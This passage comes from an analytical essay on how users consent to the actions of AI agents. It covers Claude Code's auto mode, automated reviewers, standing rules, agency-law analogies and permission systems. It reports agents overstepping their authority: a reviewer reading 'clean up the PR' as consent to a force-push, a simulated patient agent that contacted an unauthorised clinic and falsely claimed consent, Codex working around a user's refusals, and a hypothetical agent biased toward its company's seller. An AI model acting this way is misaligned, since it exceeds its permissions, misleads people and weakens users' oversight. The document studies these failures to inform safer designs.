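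This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. People working on live systems may prefer to approve each action themselves, and their sessions would contain more serious harm whichever mode they used. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be smaller in that mode even if serious incidents were just as common. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support.

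### The dangerous actions that get through

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands got through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Auto mode also lets agents work for longer without stopping, so they may attempt more dangerous actions. At the rates in the experiment, auto mode would let through more of these than manual approval only if agents attempted nearly eight times as many. If ordinary users catch 64 per cent of dangerous actions, the threshold falls to about three times as many. A developer who used to supervise one agent for an hour and now leaves several running overnight could plausibly exceed that.

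In a less favourable test in Anthropic's March report, the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent had gone beyond the task its user assigned. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

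That is a mistake about consent, like the one in Microsoft's email example, except that here a model decided, without asking the user, that a broad description covered the harmful action. Anthropic tried to correct the tendency by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The reviewer sometimes made this mistake because the user had approved a similar action earlier. The practitioner study gives a good reason not to rely on such approvals. One interviewee was careful at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Others approved without much thought when in a hurry. The study concludes that software shouldn't take repeated clicks on "Allow" as evidence that the user wants the same decision next time. For the same reason, the 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence that users are happy for the agent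 to go ahead.

### Safe actions without consent

Even an automated reviewer that blocked every harmful action would not obtain the user's consent to the actions it allowed. On the autonomous authorisation account, a user who never learns of an action can at most have authorised it in general, by setting the task and leaving auto mode on. The fair transaction account is easier to satisfy if the company explains the mode clearly and makes it easy to turn off.

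Some users do object when an agent acts without their permission, even if it does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the message first. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret."

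Auto mode would probably not have stopped the agent from sending the email. The students had asked the agent to send it, so a reviewer that checks actions against the user's request would have reason to allow the action. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still wanted to read it first, in case something needed adding or removing.

But the same students had little desire to approve the agent's other work. On a five-point scale, their desire for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a file, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be asked when an action reaches someone else and can't be undone. That fits the case for automating routine actions, but the study can't show why the scores differed, since the email task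 differed from the others in several ways and every student did the tasks in the same order. It also measured what students wanted after a single email, not whether they would keep reading previews if they got dozens a day.

Blocking an action raises a further problem, because the agent usually tries something else. One interviewee in the practitioner study refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Under auto mode, the user may not know that an action was refused.

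### Anthropic's reply and high-stakes actions

In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and described it as a regression for anyone who actually checks every action. It argues that few people do, and that a default should suit the way people behave. In its August announcement, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation. For these, the user has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

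This division of labour is reasonable, but it depends on someone recognising a high-stakes action in time. Users who follow the advice must anticipate the action and change the setting beforehand. Otherwise the reviewer has to recognise it, but may lack the facts that make it risky for a particular user. Wang, Li and Tian make the same argument about agents.

Fewer prompts might get more attention, as the rare malware warnings did, but that would depend on how often they flagged real danger. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 89 per cent of dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of harmless ones, about four blocks in five will be false alarms. Most blocks would never reach the user, because the agent would find another way to do the task. If those that did were also mostly false alarms, users might start clicking through them, as they did with Chrome's SSL warnings.

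## The case for agreeing plans and rules in advance

Better prompts and automated reviewers both deal with an action when the agent proposes it. By then the user is often busy with something else. The user could decide earlier, by approving a plan for the whole task or by setting standing rules. A standing rule is an instruction that the agent may always take a certain kind of action, may never take it, or must ask first.

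The main argument for deciding earlier is that users can be asked questions they understand. Few users can judge a shell command, but almost anyone can say whether an agent may spend their money, send messages in their name, delete their files or read their private data. In Microsoft's email example, the user could have approved a list of recipients before the agent started, or ruled out sending confidential documents. One such decision also covers many actions, so the user has fewer prompts to read.

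Users seem to engage with plans rather than approve them out of habit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of single requests. Many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety, however. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about agents, spent a long time reviewing a plan because it kept including needless parts, such as a new email service when one already existed.

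A plan also covers more than a single request. If each request had an independent 3 per cent chance of refusal, a task with 16 requests would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Users may therefore be no more likely to object to a task's plan than to at least one of its requests.

### Authority with limits

People already delegate work without approving every step. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) draws on the law that applies when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. The agent has authority to do what the principal asked for, and to use any means the agent reasonably believes the principal has agreed to.

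In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager gives an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though UPS would have cost $100 and the US Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to spend that much, because the manager stressed the urgency and set no price limit. The manager may regret the cost but would have to reimburse it.

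The example suggests that people can authorise actions they have not heard about, as long as those actions fall within a scope they understand. It also shows why the scope needs limits. If the manager had said "for under $100", the FedEx delivery would have been unauthorised.

Desai and Riedl recommend that an AI agent state its understanding of the task before it does anything irreversible. A user who first learns of the $150 charge from a receipt may be too late to change anything. If the agent explains beforehand that it has chosen FedEx because the job is urgent and has no price limit, the user can set a limit. But an agent that confirms every action would frustrate its users, so Desai and Riedl call for research on when it should ask about the scope at the start and when it should confirm a particular step.

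Desai and Riedl use agency law only as an analogy, and the analogy fails on loyalty. A human agent must put the principal's interests first, so the principal doesn't have to spell out every limit. An AI agent may serve someone else's interests. They imagine a user who asks for a phonograph under $450. One seller offers a model for $300, but the agent buys the same model for $350 from another seller because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user has no reason to suspect anything.

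### How systems turn rules into limits

Besides examining five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Some proposals let users pick from a list such as "always", "once" and "never", some accept plain language, and others require structured rules or code. To produce the system's internal rule, a model may interpret the user's words or predict the rule from the task, or the system may translate the user's choice by a fixed procedure. Depending on the proposal, a second model, ordinary software or the user then decides whether to allow each action.

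Twelve of the proposals keep the user's workload low, eleven express rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce rules without relying on a model's judgment, but none does all three. Most users would struggle to write the exact rules that ordinary software can enforce reliably. Anyone can write "don't share anything personal", but then a model probably has to decide what counts as personal.

This difficulty may explain why the five products mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and review by a model that users could barely see or control, since neither option requires users to write precise rules. Even a clear setting could mislead users. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking when it was set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require approval for every draft.

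A system can also record a rule correctly and then lose part of it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but gives the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service accepts the credential, as it should, and would also accept a message to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system breaks:

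$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq \llbracket P \rrbracket$$

Here $P$ is the policy the user approved, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives the effects those controls allow. The function $\alpha$ translates those effects into the policy's terms, and $\llbracket P \rrbracket$ is everything the policy permits. The condition means that the system must not allow anything the user's policy doesn't, and allowing a message to Bob violates it.

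### Standing rules in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well standing rules protect people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, were overreach.

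One group approved or denied each action. A second group had an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions.

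| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules did not reliably save time, and participants who used them did not rate their sense of control reliably higher or lower than either of the other groups did.

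The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In the standing-rules group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

Firm rules did better than the overall result suggests. The "never" and "allow" rules together blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered (67 per cent). When "ask" rules produced prompts, participants refused only 66 of 199 (33 per cent). Some of this difference probably arose because cautious people chose "never". The firm rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

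It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much. They allowed 66.8 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that approved every action. People with a "never" rule for a category got no prompts in it, so those who did get prompts would have been more permissive. That explains at most part of the difference. Thirty-one of the 35 participants had an "ask" rule for spending, and 19 of them approved $12 of travel insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused, 54 per cent of the group would have approved it, compared with 35 per cent of those who approved every action. Approval fatigue is also unlikely, because the standing-rules group saw fewer prompts. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

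Not all of these approvals were failures of consent. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and agrees has arguably authorised the purchase, even though it wasn't part of the task. Approvals that contradicted participants' earlier answers are more worrying. Before the simulated day, participants had said how an assistant should behave in similar situations. When an overreach prompt matched a situation for which they had answered "never", they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have been inattentive.

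Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. Without them, that group shrinks from 35 people to 16, and the gap between it and the group asked to approve every action widens to 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't seem to have caused the result. Participants also had no real money or data at stake.

A working product could protect people less well than the simulation. Yan assigned the study's actions to categories in advance, but a product would need a model to categorise actions. When Yan tested such a model separately, a "never" rule would have failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

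### Permissions that are too broad

Many developers set rules in advance, but the rules are often extremely permissive. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent of users allowed any command. Another 43 per cent had rules such as "allow anything that starts with python", which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent" because a Python program can do almost anything. Nearly everyone who had written such a rule had therefore given the agent close to unlimited permission.

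Some of these users presumably knew this and wanted the prompts to stop. Others may have meant to allow only a few harmless scripts, and their misunderstanding would have lasting effects. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, which is safer but means the company overrides the user's choice.

Users can misjudge plans as well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking flights. Different groups could edit the agent's plan, check each action as it happened, do both, or do neither. Editing plans and checking actions helped people repair faulty plans and correct mistakes, but did not make them better at telling when to trust the agent, possibly because faulty plans looked plausible. Being involved also took considerable mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their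 decisions, and made the plans worse in some tasks.

The agent in that study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Newer agents probably write fewer faulty plans, but the faults that remain may be harder for users to notice.

### Changed plans and other people

A plan that was sound when the user approved it may not stay sound, because agents often choose their next steps only after seeing the results of earlier ones. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission for one route to a goal need not cover another. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a report from a set of records. The agent could process them on the user's computer or send them to an outside analysis service. Both routes produce the report, but the second gives the records to another company.

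*Babysitting AI Agents* counts 763 user reports, 11.5 per cent of its total, in which an agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user. These are complaints, so they don't show how often agents abandon plans.

Agents can also apply a permission to something it didn't cover. In a simulated case from *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, a patient allowed the agent to contact a primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. The agent later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, which the patient had never authorised it to contact, and told the clinic that the patient had signed a consent for it.

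Users can waive their own privacy but not their friends'. In Yan's simulation, letting the assistant read private messages would also have exposed what other people had written. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders. They suggest that agents acting for several people will need ways to negotiate or obtain consent from the group. One user's standing rules can't provide the group's consent.

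Desai and Riedl propose that agents disclose that they are software, so that a restaurant or hotel could refuse to deal with them. This would help the people an agent contacts, but not those whose information it handles without contacting them.

### Narrow, revocable and temporary rules

Defenders of advance consent can reply that many of these problems come from permissions that are too broad or last too long. A rule can cap spending or expire when the task ends. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients.

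Plans can be flexible in a similar way. Zhou and Zhang propose that the user first give the agent limited permission to explore. The agent then looks for an adequate plan that needs no further permissions, and asks for more only if it can't find one. The user would see fewer requests, and each would actually extend what the agent may do. A display like Hossain and colleagues' ledger could show how the extension relates to earlier steps.

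Even a simple limit needs careful record-keeping. Suppose a user authorises one purchase, and the agent passes the job to two other agents, allowing each to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The same can happen if a shop's reply gets lost and an agent tries again. Zhou and Zhang propose that an agent reserve the permitted purchase before making it, so that no other agent can use it, and that the system keep it reserved until the outcome is known.

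Revoking permission helps less with actions that can't be undone. It can stop an agent from opening a file again, but it can't recall information that someone has already received. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. If several agents share a task, one may also carry on without learning that the user has withdrawn consent.

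Only six of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or revoke permissions after granting them, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Most of the commercial agents did better, but Claude Cowork gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when reopened.

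"Never" rules depend least on the user's foresight, because a refusal still counts even if it is uninformed. A user can forbid an agent to read bank records without imagining every reason it might do so, and can relax the rule if it proves inconvenient. To set an "allow" rule, the user needs to know more about what the agent might do. A narrower "allow" rule requires less of this knowledge, but it leaves more actions that no rule covers, and the agent would have to ask about those. Yan leaves to future research whether people with more specific rules would choose "ask" less often without spending too long setting them up.
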